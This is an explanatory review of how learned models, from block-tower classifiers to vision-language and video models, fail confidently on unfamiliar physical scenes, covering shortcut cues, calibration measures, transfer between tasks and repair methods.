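# Confident failures of learned physical reasoning outside the training distribution

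## What counts as a confident failure on an unfamiliar physical task

Learned physical reasoning means judging or predicting what objects will do with a model trained on examples rather than programmed with physical equations. The human counterpart is intuitive physics, the everyday ability to judge how objects move, collide, fall and support one another. A learned model can be almost perfect on scenes like those in its training data and still fail on scenes that differ only slightly. Such an error is a confident failure if the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer, states it with high certainty, or gives it with little variation across repeated samples.

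Two towers each have four equal cubes, and each cube sits slightly to the right of the one below. The offset is 0.2 of a cube's width in the first tower and 0.3 in the second. In both towers, each cube's centre lies above the cube beneath, so each cube would stay in place if nothing stood on it. But a tower stands only if, at every contact surface, the combined centre of mass of all the cubes above lies over that surface. In the first tower, the centre of mass of the upper three cubes is 0.4 of a width to the right of the bottom cube's centre, inside the edge at 0.5, and the tower stands. In the second, it is 0.6 of a width to the right, so the tower falls. A model that predicts with 95% confidence that each tower will stand is confidently wrong about the second.

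The 95% is an illustration, but this kind of misleading cue has been tested. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) built towers in which judging each block's support separately gives the wrong answer, and found that this cue misled a neural network. They measured the network's accuracy, not its confidence.

### The tasks

*A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* (Duan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's tasks into predicting outcomes, predicting trajectories, inferring properties such as mass, generating future frames, detecting impossible events, and other tasks. Most of the evidence on unfamiliar scenes comes from four kinds of test.

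Judging support is the oldest of these tasks. The model sees a picture of stacked blocks and predicts whether they will fall. *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) traces the task to a 2013 study of human judgments by the cognitive scientists Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum. In 2016, researchers at Facebook trained a network to make the same judgment directly from images. The task is easy to score because there are two possible answers and the positions of the blocks determine which is right.

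In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested how well a video generator, a model that produces video from text or opening frames, could continue a motion. They gave it the first three frames of a simulated 32-frame clip, which are enough to determine the ball's speed, and had it generate the rest. A program then located the ball in each generated frame, calculated its velocity, and averaged the absolute difference from the true velocity.

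Other tests ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, about an image. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes with the top one out of line. In one task, the model had to say whether the tower was stable. In another, it had to give, as a whole number, the distance to move the top cube sideways so that it sat squarely. Both answers depend on how far the cube is from the centre, so the pair tests whether a skill learned on one task carries over to an unfamiliar task with familiar pictures.

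Violation of expectation is a method from infant psychology, where researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Applied to models, it tests whether a model rates an impossible event as less plausible than a matched possible one. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) uses sets of four clips in which a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops. The number of objects stays the same in the possible clips, while in the impossible clips one object becomes two or two become one. The possible and impossible clips consist of exactly the same frames, so only the order of the frames distinguishes them. The model gives each clip a plausibility score, which can be based on its error in predicting the frames, and passes if the possible clips score higher.

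The method assumes that if a model's predictions capture real physics, possible videos should produce less surprise than impossible ones, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) sets out. That need not hold for every pair of videos. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a pair in which three models had a larger prediction error for the possible video, at the spot where the impossible one violated physics. The suggested reason, still untested, is that the possible video contained motion that the impossible one lacked. A surprise score can therefore reflect how hard a clip is to predict as well as how odd its physics is.

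### Distance from the training data

A test case is in-distribution if it comes from the same range and mix of cases as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a generator on clips of a ball moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, in their simulator's units. A new clip at 3.1 would be in-distribution, even if no training clip had exactly that speed. They tested the generator on speeds from 1.0 to 2.5, which required extrapolation, or prediction beyond the values seen in training.

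Another of their training sets covered speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, with none in between. Predicting the motion of a ball at 2.5 is then interpolation, or prediction between values seen in training, even though the nearest training speed is 1.25 away. As the gap narrows, the test gradually becomes an in-distribution one. With two variables, such as the speeds of two colliding balls, "between" means inside the region that the training cases surround.

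A case can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose the training clips show small balls only at speed 1.0 and large balls only at speed 4.0. A small ball at 4.0 then has a familiar size and a familiar speed, but the two never appear together in training. In a more complex version of this test, Kang and colleagues drew four objects at a time from eight types, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten of those combinations out of training.

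Each of these labels depends on the model's training data as well as the scene. A ball at speed 2.0 is out-of-distribution for a model trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 but not for one trained on 1.0 to 4.0. Kang and colleagues could identify exactly which scenes were out-of-distribution because they trained their generators from scratch on clips they had made themselves. Nobody outside the company can do this for a large commercial model. Developers also train such models in stages, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. An input may be common in the broad data of the first stage but rare in the instructions and answers of a later one. According to the paper, the first-stage data are often partly or wholly unobservable, especially for proprietary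 language and video models.

Developers have become less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average developer's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Researchers can sometimes estimate what a model has seen. *OODBench* (2026), a test set of unusual images for vision-language models, compares a matching image collection with the training data of open models and estimates that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten of those models. For closed models, it uses a separate, indirect argument. So when a commercial model fails on a strange scene, the scene may lie outside its training data, or the model may have learned familiar material badly. A success is just as ambiguous, because the training data may have included the case.

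### Where confidence shows

The definition of confidence depends on the kind of output. A classifier that predicts whether a tower will fall outputs two numbers, one for "falls" and one for "stands". The softmax function usually turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of both. The classifier's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. If one number exceeds the other by about 2.9, the confidence is 95%.

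A vision-language model can state its confidence in words or numbers. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had models write a score from 0 to 10 after reasoning through a problem. A tester can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Answering "stable" nine times out of ten shows more confidence than answering it six times. The written score may not match the tone of the reasoning before it. In one of the paper's examples, a model working on a mathematical problem interrupted itself six times with phrases like "let me recheck", reached a wrong answer, and still gave itself 9 out of 10.

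For a video generator, the corresponding measure is the spread of its samples. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, expanded each text prompt into ten more specific versions, generated ten videos from each, and measured the spread of the results. Part of the spread reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from ambiguity in the request. "A ball rolls" leaves the speed open, so the samples should differ. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and only this part indicates that the task is beyond the model. In the motion task the opening frames fix the speed, so a wide spread of continuations would reflect epistemic uncertainty. If ten continuations all accelerate a slow ball to the same wrong speed, the generator has failed confidently.

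A single predicted trajectory does not show how confident the model was, because even a sharp, steady picture of it does not indicate whether the next sample would follow the same path. The velocity error that Kang and colleagues computed measures only how wrong a clip is. Measuring confidence requires further samples or an added component. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) adds a small network, trained alongside the generator, that estimates how likely each tiny patch of each frame is to be accurate.

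Violation-of-expectation scores compare a model's reactions to two events that it did not produce. Low surprise at an impossible event is the closest result to a confident failure on such a test.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between how sure a model is and how often it is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use to define it, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

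$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of predictions in bin *m*. An early version in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins.

In a hypothetical example, a model judges 100 familiar towers and 100 changed ones, each with 95% confidence, so every prediction falls into the same confidence bin.

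| Towers | Number | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 95% | 94 | 1 point |
| Changed | 100 | 95% | 51 | 44 points |
| Both together | 200 | 95% | 145 | 22.5 points |

The model is very nearly calibrated on familiar towers, but on the changed towers it performs at about chance with the same confidence. The overall calibration gap depends on the proportion of changed towers. If only one tower in twenty were changed, the gap would be about 3 points and the problem would be easy to miss. A calibration error therefore means little without a description of the test cases, and the error for unfamiliar scenes has to be computed on those scenes alone.

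The six errors in the familiar row were also made at 95% confidence, so each is a confident failure on its own. But a calibrated model by definition gets about one in twenty answers wrong at that level, so overconfidence can be established only across many answers. A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model can identify its own mistakes. If this model lowered its confidence to 94% on every familiar tower, its calibration error there would be zero, but it would still be equally confident in its six wrong answers and its right ones. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to this measure, that a model can score well by learning how often it tends to be right at each level of difficulty, without checking its reasoning in any particular case.

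Calibration varies among families of neural networks. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than their predecessors, but that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families were both accurate and well calibrated.

The expected calibration error also requires answers that are either right or wrong, but a generated video can be wrong by any amount. Mei and colleagues therefore use a rank correlation to measure whether videos with higher uncertainty tend to be less accurate.

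### Inaccurate, overconfident and plausible-looking errors

The same invented towers illustrate how inaccuracy differs from overconfidence. If the model had reported 51% confidence on the changed towers, it would have made the same 49 mistakes but had no calibration gap. Its users would have had a warning and could have measured the tower or asked someone else. Most of the experiments report a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, which does not show whether the model's confidence was low enough to warn users. The tower study by Fuchs and colleagues reports accuracy, the motion study by Kang and colleagues reports velocity error, and the vision-language study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reports accuracy and a reward for well-placed blocks.

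Whether an error looks plausible depends on the viewer. Kang and colleagues describe clips in which a ball meets a gap of almost its own width. The generated outcome looks reasonable but is wrong, because the ball and the gap differ by only about a pixel. *Physion-Eval* (2026) uses two studies to separate viewers' perception from the physics. In one, 16 untrained people try to notice that something is wrong. In the other, experts mark when a clip goes wrong and which physical principle it breaks.

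Realism is a poor guide to physical correctness. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) measured realism by how often another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed to tell a generated clip from a real one, and found no significant correlation between realism and physical understanding. Gemini may not be a reliable judge, since its explanations often had little to do with what the clips showed. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) used human raters, who scored each video from 1 to 4 for plausibility and, separately, for whether it followed the physical property stated in the prompt. MAGI had the highest average plausibility of the generators but the lowest average on the stated property.

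Neither score measures a generator's confidence. Most viewers might accept a clip in which the tower with the larger offset stays upright. Only further samples from the same opening frames would show whether the generator produces that outcome every time or one time in three.

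## Judging whether block towers stand from misleading visual cues

Block towers are useful for studying misleading cues because one short rule determines whether a tower stands, so researchers can build towers in which a tempting cue suggests the wrong answer.

### The support rule and the cue

Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, gave the general form of the support rule, for a single stack of convex objects, one per level, at rest on flat ground. Number the blocks from 1 at the bottom to *n* at the top. Let *m*ⱼ be the mass of block *j*, **r**ⱼ its centre of mass, and *A*ᵢ the area where block *i* touches the block above it. The stack stands if, and only if, for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1, the point

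$$\frac{m_{i+1}\mathbf{r}_{i+1} + \dots + m_n\mathbf{r}_n}{m_{i+1} + \dots + m_n}$$

lies directly above *A*ᵢ. This point is the centre of mass of everything above the contact. For equal blocks, it is the average of their centres.

The cue is a simpler test that considers each block alone and checks whether its centre lies over the block below. Fuchs and colleagues call a tower locally stable if it passes this test and globally stable if it satisfies the full rule. A tower can be locally stable without being globally stable, and vice versa.

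Three equal blocks, each 1 unit wide, with their centres at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, form a leaning tower like the falling one described earlier. Each upper block would balance on the one below it if nothing sat on top of it. But the top two blocks together have their centre of mass at 0.6, which is past the bottom block's edge at 0.5, so the tower falls.

In a second tower, the centres are at 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The middle block would tip without the top block, because its centre is beyond the edge of the bottom block. With the top block in place, the pair has its centre of mass at 0.4, inside the area of contact with the bottom block, which runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The middle block also supports the top block, so the completed tower stands, though nobody could build it by placing one block at a time and letting go. The cue gives the wrong answer for both towers.

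Such towers are rare unless someone builds them deliberately. With two blocks, the cue and the rule are the same test, because only one block sits above the only contact. With three, if each upper block lands at a random sideways position up to a full width from the block below, the cue is right for 15 towers out of 16. A network could therefore do very well on random towers by learning the cue alone. The cue would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not physically determine it.

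### Networks trained on simulated towers

*Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (Lerer, Gross and Fergus, 2016) describes the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers used a video-game engine to simulate 180,000 stacks of two, three or four blocks, half of which fell, and kept 12,288 for testing. They also built 493 real towers from painted wooden cubes and filmed what happened when they lifted the pole steadying each one.

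PhysNet, which also learned to predict where the blocks would end up, was the best network on the simulated towers. It judged 89.1% of them correctly, but only 66.7% of the real ones. A network's score on simulated towers revealed little about how it would do on real ones. GoogLeNet scored 86.5% on simulated towers whether or not it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but on real towers it scored 69.0% with that training and 59.2% without it. Ten people who had practised on 50 towers with feedback did about as well as PhysNet on the real towers, but PhysNet beat all of them on the simulated ones.

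The researchers also left one tower height out of training. PhysNet scored 77.3% on four-block towers after training on two and three blocks, compared with 84.7% after training on all three heights. The gap was smaller for three-block towers, a case of interpolation, where PhysNet scored 84.5% when they were left out of training and 87.9% when they were included.

Lerer and colleagues took these small drops as evidence that the networks used local features of the picture rather than memorizing whole arrangements. They also covered parts of each picture with a grey patch, and in their examples PhysNet's prediction changed most when the patch hid an unstable contact or a block that kept the tower from falling. The result with the stabilizing block fits the support rule better than the cue, but it comes from a single picture. The other evidence counts against memorization but not against the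 shortcut, because the cue is itself a local feature. A third of the towers also had only two blocks, and for those towers the cue is always right.

*To Fall Or Not To Fall* (Li, Azimi and colleagues, 2016), which appeared a few days later, used larger piles. A network trained on piles of 4 and 6 blocks correctly judged 69.9% of piles of 10 and 14 blocks, while one trained on the large piles correctly judged 86.9% of the small ones. Most of this difference seems to arise because large piles are harder to judge, although the researchers attributed it to richer features learned from complex scenes. A network trained on all sizes, with twice as many pictures, averaged about 76% on the large piles and 94% on the small ones. Compared with that network, those tested on unfamiliar sizes scored about six points lower on large piles and seven points lower on small ones.

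Accuracy fell much further when training covered only one height. Mirza, Courville and Bengio (2016), in *Generalizable Features from Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on four-block towers and obtained 87% on new four-block towers, 75.5% on five blocks and 52.5% on three, which is close to chance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had found the same drop from four blocks to three. A likely reason is that Mirza and colleagues used smaller random shifts for taller towers, so a shift that would usually bring down a four-block tower could be harmless in a three-block one. They suggest that a stable short tower can match an arrangement that is unstable in a taller one. If so, the network had learned to use the size of the shifts as a shortcut for judging stability.

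Mirza and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a second network on videos, without stability labels, to predict the last frame from the first. They then gave the classifier this predicted frame as well as the original picture, and its accuracy on three-block towers rose from 52.5% to 80.5%. Adding the predicted frame did not help a classifier trained on five-block towers, whose accuracy on three-block towers stayed below 60%.

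ShapeStacks, the dataset that Groth and colleagues released with their statement of the rule, has 20,000 simulated stacks of cubes, cuboids, cylinders and spheres, up to six objects high. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that Inception v4, an image classifier, scored 77.7% on simulated stacks of all shapes after training on cubes alone, compared with 84.9% after training on all shapes.

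Groth and colleagues took the 77.7% to suggest that the network had learned the centre-of-mass principle, but their construction test gives that view less support. They used the classifiers to build towers, placing each new object where predicted stability was highest. The classifier trained on cubes worked with cubes but largely failed with other shapes. The one trained on all shapes did better, and some of its towers reached 12 objects, twice the height of the tallest training towers. In most attempts, the method also placed a counterweight on a stack that would otherwise have collapsed, which centring each block on the one below cannot achieve.

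A third piece of evidence comes from blurring small patches of pictures of unstable stacks. The most sensitive point fell in the region around the failure 79.9% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the region is so large that a random point on the tower would fall inside it 59.0% of the time.

### Setting the cue against the rule

None of these experiments separated towers on which the cue is right from towers on which it is wrong. Fuchs and colleagues did, using 4,000 simulated towers split evenly among four categories. In the two easy categories, the cue and the rule give the same answer, because the towers either pass both tests or fail both at the same place. In the two hard categories, they give different answers. Leaning towers fall even though each block alone would rest on the one below, and counterbalanced towers stand even though one block alone would tip.

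The researchers rendered each tower from 16 angles and trained Inception v4 to predict whether it would stand. They trained it on all four categories, on the easy ones only, or on the hard ones only, and always tested it on all four.

| Training towers | Easy, stands | Easy, falls | Hard, leaning (falls) | Hard, counterbalanced (stands) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
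| Easy only | 98% | 97% | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Hard only | 35% | 66% | 67% | 34% | 51% |

If the network had used the support rule alone, it would have done equally well on easy and hard towers. But even after training on both easy and hard towers, it made three times as many errors on the hard ones. After training on easy towers only, its error rate was about 2.5% on easy towers and 33.5% on hard ones, 13 times as high. Testing it only on easy towers would have missed this problem. The network had still learned something between the cue and the rule, because the cue is wrong for every hard tower and the network judged about two-thirds of them correctly.

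The 51% after training on hard towers has a different cause. The network had not learned the task at all, so this result is a failure of training rather than generalization. In the table, it correctly judged two-thirds of the towers that fall and one-third of those that stand, in both familiar and unfamiliar categories, which means it predicted a fall about two times in three whatever the tower. The cue always points the wrong way in that training set, so a network that had learned to reverse it would have judged every hard tower correctly and got every easy tower wrong.

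General-purpose models are prone to a related mistake. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, tested nine open vision-language models on ShapeStacks, and none reached 60%. All nine were more likely to answer "unstable" when the layers were visibly misaligned, even though many such stacks are balanced. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can raise a model's scores on towers without removing its difficulty with unfamiliar tasks.

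### Training a network to use or ignore a feature

The neural stethoscope in the title of the study by Fuchs and colleagues is a small network attached to a layer of the main one. It learns a side task from the main network's internal activations. The main network has its own loss, *L*ᵧ, which measures its error in predicting whether the tower stands. The stethoscope has a loss *L*ₛ for the side task. Training adjusts the main network's weights, θ, to reduce a combination of the two:

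$$L_{y,s}(\theta,\psi) = L_y(\theta) + \lambda\,L_s(\theta,\psi)$$

The stethoscope's own weights, ψ, always change so as to reduce *L*ₛ. The number λ determines what happens to the main network:

- **λ = 0:** The stethoscope has no effect on the main network. It acts as a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from another model's internal activations.
- **λ > 0:** The main network learns to make the side task easier. This is auxiliary training.
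- **λ < 0:** The main network learns to make the side task harder, while the stethoscope goes on trying to solve it. This is adversarial training.

When used as a probe, the stethoscope predicted local stability most accurately from an intermediate layer, while its accuracy on global stability kept rising in later layers. Fuchs and colleagues concluded that the local stability cue was a nuisance to suppress and the location of the failure was useful information to promote.

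They added an auxiliary task to the training of the network that had seen only hard towers: naming the contact at which the tower fails. Average accuracy over all four categories rose from 51% to 90%. The extra labels marked where the tower breaks the stability rule, which the "stands" and "falls" labels did not. The gain depended on λ, the weight given to the auxiliary task. A very small value had too little effect, and a very large one made the auxiliary task dominate the main one until accuracy fell back to chance.

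Adversarial training countered the shortcut in the network trained on easy towers. The side task was to predict local stability, and the main network was trained to make that prediction difficult. To keep training numerically stable, the researchers replaced the negative term with a positive one that used reversed labels. Accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, while accuracy on easy towers stayed high. Auxiliary training on the same side task lowered accuracy on hard towers because it made the network rely more on the cue.

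The adversarial method hides the cue but does not remove it from the main network. When the researchers froze that network after adversarial training and kept training the stethoscope, the stethoscope recovered its full accuracy on local stability. Their explanation is that the main network had kept changing how it represented the cue, and the stethoscope could not adapt fast enough. The final layers, which make the prediction, apparently could not make full use of the cue either.

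Both repairs require knowledge that a developer may lack. The adversarial repair requires someone to identify the cue, label it, and supply labelled pictures in which it conflicts with the rule. The stethoscope learned local stability from all four categories, although the main network received "stands" or "falls" labels for easy towers only. The method could not work with easy towers alone, because the local stability labels would match the "stands" or "falls" labels, and suppressing the cue would also suppress the answer.

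### Repairs without a named cue

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for training data in which the shortcut and the right feature always agree. They give one network several outputs, called heads. All the heads must fit the training labels, but their predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting must be as statistically independent of one another as possible. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. With towers, one head might follow the cue and another the support rule, and labels for a few leaning or counterbalanced towers would show which is better. Lee and colleagues tested the method on images and text, but not on towers. The developer doesn't need to name the cue but must still have pictures from the unfamiliar setting.

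Another method works from the training data alone, but that data must contain some exceptions to the shortcut, and the easy towers contain none. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes the method, which applies a fixed disturbance to each training example after training and records which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often for examples that break the shortcut, so the developer can retrain with more weight on those examples. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading cue, this raised the lowest accuracy in any group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when group labels were used.

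Another approach is to build the relations between blocks into the model. *StackGen3D* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain network with one of almost the same size that passes information between touching blocks. The second network's inputs include the contact areas and the mass each block carries. After training on simple stacks, both networks judged roughly 90% of blocks correctly in new simple stacks. On complex stacks, the plain network's accuracy fell to 46.9%, while the second network's was 92.7%.

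These raw percentages exaggerate the gap, because 85.1% of the blocks in the complex stacks were stable, and a model that always answered "stable" would have scored the same. Averaging the accuracy on stable and unstable blocks gives 67.2% for the plain network and 86.1% for the relational network. The advantage is still large, but the relational network receives the geometry and mass of each block as input, while a classifier given only a picture has to infer them.

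### How sure the networks were

Fuchs et al., Mirza et al. and Groth et al. measured accuracy but not confidence. None of the tower studies from 2016 to 2019 tested calibration.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing for overconfidence. They sorted their network's confidence into five levels and found that the distribution resembled people's ratings on a five-point scale from "definitely unstable" to "definitely stable". But they did not separate right answers from wrong ones, which such a test requires.

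Lerer and colleagues plotted how many falling towers PhysNet correctly detected against how many standing towers it wrongly flagged, as they varied the threshold on its predicted probability of a fall. The resulting curve depends only on the order of the probabilities, so pushing them all towards 0% or 100% without changing their order would leave it the same.

PhysNet's predictions of where the blocks would end up contain more information. On difficult towers they often spread over a wide area, a sign of uncertainty. The researchers scored these predictions by the probability the network gave to each pixel's correct label. For four-block towers, the typical probability (the geometric mean) was about 83% when the network had trained on towers of that height and 70% when it had not. The score cannot distinguish between the possible reasons for the lower figure, which could be more mistakes,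 greater confidence in the mistakes, or justified uncertainty.

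## Vision-language models that do not carry a skill to a related task

Each of the tower networks of the 2010s learned a single task. A vision-language model has already learned from a vast range of pictures and text before it is trained on towers, so one might expect what it learns from them to apply more widely. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested whether it does.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the group gave pretrained models tests from cognitive science. The models struggled with block towers and with cause and effect, and their answers matched people's poorly. A second study from the group, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), trained models on correct answers to questions about physics and causes. The models improved in the area they had trained on but did not seem to acquire intuitions that carried over to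 other areas. One possible reason was that they had only copied correct answers, whereas children learn about blocks partly by playing with them. The 2026 study therefore added learning by trial and error.

### Four tasks with the same blocks

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each of four tasks, using 10,000 pictures per task. Two of the tasks were described earlier: judging stability and moving the top cube sideways. The other two used pictures of a cube on the floor beside a neat tower. In one, the model gave the sideways distance that would bring the cube over the tower, and in the other it also gave the height to lift the cube.

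They trained the model on each task in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it makes 16 attempts at each picture, a program scores them, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. A stability judgment earned 1 point if right and 0 if wrong. A sideways move that produced a stable tower earned

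$$20\,e^{-d^2}$$

points, where *d* is the remaining distance from the best position, so a perfect move earned 20. A move that left the tower unstable earned between −2 and 0. An answer in the wrong form cost 1 point in the stability task and 5 in the others.

The table gives the average score on new pictures for three of the tasks, with reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning second.

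| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to move the top cube | Trained to move the cube beside the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability (maximum 1) | 0.943 / 0.969 | 0.788 / 0.624 | 0.503 / 0.596 |
| Moving the top cube (maximum 20) | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
| Moving the cube beside the tower (maximum 20) | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 |

Every copy did very well on its own task, including those trained to give two distances, which scored 17.3 and 19.9. But a model that could centre the top cube almost perfectly scored just below zero on average when the cube started on the floor. A good move earns up to 20 points, so this score means that very few cubes ended up in a stable position. The answer to both tasks is one whole number between −600 and 600, and the correct answers differ only in that they are larger for the floor task. The task requires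 little physics beyond finding the middle of the tower, so the model failed to carry over the link between a distance in the picture and a number.

The skill carried over better between different questions about the same pictures. After reinforcement learning on moving the top cube, the model judged stability with a score of 0.788. (The paper's running text gives 0.624 for both training methods, but its main results table and an appendix table give 0.788 for reinforcement learning.) Not all of that score is transfer, because the model was already above chance before tower training. The 10.6 in the opposite direction, from judging stability to moving the cube, is also hard to interpret, because a model that always answered 0 would leave the cube where it was and still earn points for every tower that already stood.

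Some of the low scores result from answers in the wrong form. The model trained by reinforcement learning to give two distances kept giving two when the task required one, and scored 5.4. It scored 12.8 when only answers in the right form were counted, still below the 19.3 that its supervised counterpart scored with all answers counted. On stability, 5,770 of the reinforcement-learning model's 10,000 answers were in the wrong form, which lowered its score to −0.264, although 74% of the rest were right.

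Training by trial and error had no clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy correct answers. Larger models did not solve the problem either. A 32-billion-parameter version carried some skill from moving the top cube to judging stability, but only after supervised fine-tuning. Another model, trained on sequences that showed the results of two earlier moves before asking for a third, learned that task but could not do the single-picture version. A model trained on single pictures could not do the sequences.

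The researchers then tested the models on 100 of the Facebook experiment's photographs of real wooden towers. The models trained to judge stability scored 0.60 after reinforcement learning and 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, below the human average. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so these scores are barely distinguishable from guessing.

### Information the model has but does not use

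A model might contain the information needed for a new task and still fail to use it. To check for this, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations for 600 pictures. The probes could predict both the tower's stability and the top cube's offset from the original model's activations, before any training on towers, and fine-tuning made little difference to their accuracy. The original model's answers about stability were much less accurate than the probes' predictions.

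The researchers suggest that the probes succeed on stability because the camera angle and cube size never change, so a few pixels along the picture's horizontal centre line are enough to determine whether the tower stands. A probe that relies on those pixels shows only that the model's activations preserve them, not that the model has computed anything about balance.

Relearning gives better evidence of a shared skill. The researchers tested this on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which showed no direct transfer from moving the top cube to judging stability. They then gave the original model and copies that had already learned to move the cube a little supervised training on stability. The copies that had learned by supervised fine-tuning passed the chance baseline within 5 steps, while the original model needed 25. Part of that head start came from knowing how to format an answer. But after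 100 steps, the original model's answers were all in the right format and it still scored lower. The copies with earlier supervised training reached 0.78 to 0.84, and those with earlier reinforcement learning reached 0.59 to 0.75. The reinforcement-learning copy trained longest did worst, which suggests that it had become too specialized.

Reinforcement learning did have an advantage when the older model learned two tasks one after the other. After reinforcement learning on the cube beside the tower and then on stability, it could still do both tasks, although it often used the wrong answer format for the first. A model trained on the same sequence by supervised fine-tuning quickly lost the first skill, while one that learned both tasks together kept them reasonably well. Even the reinforcement-learning model could not move the top cube, though it had learned to move cubes and had seen the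 top-cube pictures.

These models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained only small sets of added weights. The results show that such models learn narrow skills from narrow training, but they do not rule out wider transfer in a larger model trained on many physical tasks.

### Unusual tools

A thick hardcover book can drive a nail because, like a hammer, it is hard and heavy. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image and video generators, rather than models that answer questions, could carry a skill over to unusual tools like this. Each of its 80 everyday tasks had one regular tool, two unusual tools that would work, and two that could not work, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. One version of the prompt left the generator to predict the outcome, and another stated it.

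Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI model, scored how well OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 predicted the outcome of tool use. Sora 2 met 63% of the criteria for a correct interaction with regular tools, 40% with unusual tools and 36% with impossible ones. Human raters gave higher scores of 72%, 49% and 45%, but found the same decline. In one typical error with an impossible tool, a video generator showed a sponge cutting a carrot as if the sponge were rigid.

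Li, Hong and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to weak reasoning about what objects can do, but their scores suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the difficulty lies in drawing an unfamiliar combination at all, whatever the generator has learned about hardness and weight. A separate measure, which checks whether the right tool and objects appear with the right properties, fell just as far for Sora 2, from 66% to 44% and 39%. Stating the outcome in the prompt hardly helped, and the interaction scores were 64%, 38% and 37%. If the generator's problem were predicting the outcome, it should have improved when the prompt supplied it.

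### Failures to see

Many apparent failures of physical reasoning could be failures of perception. A model that cannot see how far a block sticks out of a tower will misjudge the tower's stability, however well it reasons. There is good evidence that models see simple scenes badly. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* in January 2026, the best model scored 20.5% at counting blocks in three-dimensional piles, while people scored 100%. Newer models have since replaced it, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving the picture or reconstructing it wrongly, ahead of errors in the reasoning approach.

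An example in *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) shows how misperception can lead to a firm physical prediction. Three models were shown a video of a hand reaching for a block near the bottom of a Jenga tower. One counted two blocks in the row and predicted that the tower would fall because only one would be left to carry the weight. Another predicted that the tower would stay up, on the grounds that it was still standing in all 16 frames. Both predictions were stated without qualification, and at least one was wrong.

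*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) tests seeing and reasoning separately on the same scenes, using six models and 2,110 videos in which an object moves towards a goal. The main question was whether the object would reach the goal. Three other questions checked whether the model had detected the object, the goal and anything hidden that affected the motion, and two checked its understanding of the motion and the spatial relations.

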